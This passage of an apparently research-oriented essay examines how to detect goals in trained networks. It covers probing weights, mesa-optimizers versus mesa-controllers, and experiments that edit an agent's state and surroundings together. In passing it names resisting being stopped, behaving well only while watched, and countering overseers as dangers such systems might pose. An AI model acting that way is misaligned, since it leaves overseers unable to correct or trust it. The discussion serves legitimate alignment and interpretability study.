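That argument doesn't apply to tendencies that stay the same whatever the instruction, because a network never has to look up a tendency that never changes. The Sokoban player's preference for short routes seems to have no stored value behind it, and the same may be true of the maze solver's tendency to head for the corner. The third premise is therefore weak for tasks set by a user but considerably stronger for a network's standing dispositions. Many of the things that worry safety researchers, such as a general tendency to resist being stopped, would be standing dispositions.

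### Rajcic and Søgaard's case against measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue more radically that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching behaviour or by looking inside the system.

The behavioural measure that Rajcic and Søgaard criticize comes from MacDermott and colleagues. It scores how well one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it is maximizing some quantity. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese gets a high score, and one that wanders at random gets a low one. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good and searching looks the same as wandering. The measure gives zero in that case, which Rajcic and Søgaard accept may deal with the simplest examples, but they raise two further problems. First, a mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any piece,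 or just to stop being hungry, and one can always describe the goal in more detail. Second, if two mice watch each other, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, which puts loops into the causal diagram and makes the calculation grow exponentially with the number of decisions. This difficulty comes from the mice reasoning about each other's reasoning rather than from loops alone, since Beer's equations are also full of loops.

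Looking inside avoids some of this but has its own difficulties. Different systems can realize the same goal in different ways, as Albantakis's two perfect animats did with different wiring, and one system may contain several mechanisms for the same goal. A probe that has learned one of these realizations may miss the others. A goal can also depend partly on the system's surroundings. If a mouse has learned to look for yellow things in a world where the yellow things are cheese, its goal is cheese only because of what that world contains, and studying its brain alone would not reveal that.

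The second point is very close to what the evolved agents show, but it doesn't make the question unanswerable. An experimenter can put yellow wax and white cheese in the maze and see where the mouse goes. The result will rule out some descriptions of what the mouse wants. It won't settle every refinement of "wants cheese", but an inspector seldom needs it to.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 linear feedforward networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Each task was to separate points drawn from two bell-shaped clouds, whose centres and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained a linear and a non-linear probe to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for a meaningful test, both probes performed at chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the probes' biases could be responsible, but they think the deeper reason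 is that goals have no unique signature in the weights.

The experiment is weak evidence about agents, because a classifier that sorts points isn't pursuing anything; it gives an answer and stops. It lacks every feature that made the evolved agents interesting: its answer doesn't affect what it receives next, it has no endpoint to return to after a disturbance, and it has no surroundings that could supply part of the goal.

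A probe's failure to find a classifier's task in its weights isn't strong evidence that the task is absent from them. In a single-layer linear network, the weights have to point roughly from one cloud of data points to the other. Two fixed tasks with differently placed clouds should therefore produce visibly different weights, and it would be surprising if a probe missed the difference. With more layers, the weights can contain the task in a form that is hard to read. For example, a network might multiply its input by a and then by b, with one task requiring the output to rise with the input and the other requiring it to fall. Training for the rising task can leave both weights positive or both negative, and training for the falling task leaves exactly one negative, which can be either. If all these outcomes are equally common, you can't tell the task from either weight alone, but you always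 can from the sign of ab. A larger network has many more such combinations, and 1,000 examples may be too few for a probe to learn the right one. Running each network on a few test points would reveal its task immediately.

Rajcic and Søgaard support their view with a study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, in which neurons tracked progress through a task instead of representing the goal itself. A record of progress is still an internal state that could guide behaviour, although someone looking for a representation of the goal would overlook it. For AI systems, Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how goal-directed behaviour arises among agents in realistic simulations, without first assuming inner goals. They admit that people may come to use the systems in ways that no present simulation covers. This is a weakness of relying on simulation alone, because predicting behaviour in conditions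 nobody has simulated requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

### Search, control and architecture

The best-known definition of an inner goal in the AI alignment literature is much narrower than Heylighen's. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective, and that explicitly represents this objective. They call an optimizer produced by training a "mesa-optimizer", a term Taufeeque and colleagues applied to the Sokoban networks. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer by this definition, and neither is the light-seeker. It is clearer that the Sokoban networks search internally than that they explicitly represent an objective.

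The definition covers a real danger, because a system that searches over plans can find one that nobody anticipated, such as behaving well only while someone is watching. But a researcher who looked only for mesa-optimizers would miss systems that steer without searching. Abram Demski's 2020 post *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control* distinguishes the two. In mesa-search, a trained system looks through options and picks one that scores well, while in mesa-control it steers towards an outcome as it goes along. The evolved agents are good small examples of mesa-control.

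A controller that doesn't search over possible plans is probably less dangerous than an equally skilled system that does, because it is limited to responses that training or evolution has already shaped. Failing to find a represented objective in a network is therefore somewhat reassuring, but less so if the training was varied. A controller shaped by millions of different situations could respond effectively to most of what its overseers might try, without comparing plans.

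In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. An obvious counterexample is a giant table that lists the right action for every situation. Garrabrant replied that finding such a table among all the useless ones would take an agent-like process. He therefore proposed a broader version of the claim, in which the agent-like architecture may be in the program, in the history that produced it, or in whatever drew our attention to it.

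The evolved agents fit Garrabrant's longer version. De Croon and colleagues found their best four-entry table by scoring every possible one, and a genetic algorithm likewise searches among networks using a score that refers to the target. The search and the represented objective were both in the experimenter's program. That would offer little reassurance to someone inspecting a trained network, because gradient descent gives every trained network a similar history. The inspector needs to find out whether any of that architecture ended up inside the network, and the longer version is consistent with either answer.

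### Changing the network and its surroundings together

A search could allow for all this by testing the network while it is acting. Timing matters because a state may affect the outcome only briefly. Fitzpatrick's kicks changed what his agent did with a diamond only during about 50 of some 300 steps. A single kick to the right neuron at a random moment would have missed that period five times out of six, and ten such kicks on separate trials would all have missed it about 16 per cent of the time. Many experiments on language models edit activations at only one or two fixed points, such as just before the answer, and could also miss a decision made elsewhere.

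Changing the environment as well as the network helps to distinguish mechanisms that look alike when the experimenter changes only the network. The table shows how three simple agents should behave if the experimenter intervenes when they are halfway to the target.

| | Experimenter moves the target | Experimenter hides the target | Experimenter hides it and briefly edits the internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
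| Agent with a fixed stored target | Goes to the old place | Goes to the old place | Goes to the edited place |
| Agent that stores where it last saw the target | Follows the target | Goes to the last place it saw | Goes to the edited place |
| Agent that only tracks a visible target | Follows the target | Stops or wanders | No lasting change |

An experimenter can hide the target to find out whether the agent has stored anything about it, then edit the agent's state while the target is hidden to find out where. Edits made while the target is in view are harder to interpret, because a sustained edit can redirect even the light-seeker, which stores no target, and an agent that does store the target may correct a brief edit when it next looks at the target. A language model's surroundings include the task text and the model's earlier reasoning, so an experimenter should also edit or remove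 these separately from the activations.

The experimenter should measure where the agent ends up and not just its next move, because the coupled system may compensate for a changed move a few steps later, as the kidneys and muscles do for a drink of water. The strength of the disturbance also matters. In Cool and colleagues' creatures, large changes of heading occurred only after long recoveries in which the creature's shape became badly distorted. Gentle tests would have suggested that damage hardly affects heading. In a trained network, however, a strong disturbance may push activations outside their normal range, and the experimenter has to weigh that risk when choosing how strong to make it.

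Comparing activations under different instructions won't reveal a standing disposition, which is the same under all of them. One alternative is to change the surroundings until the behaviour breaks down, and find which parts of the network affect when that happens. The light-seeker settles midway between two lamps until they are about 2.09 units apart. Doubling or halving k leaves that threshold unchanged, but doubling d, the distance between the sensors, from 0.5 to 1 raises it to about 2.40. The sensor spacing therefore helps determine where the agent comes to rest, though someone looking for a goal would probably not think to examine it.
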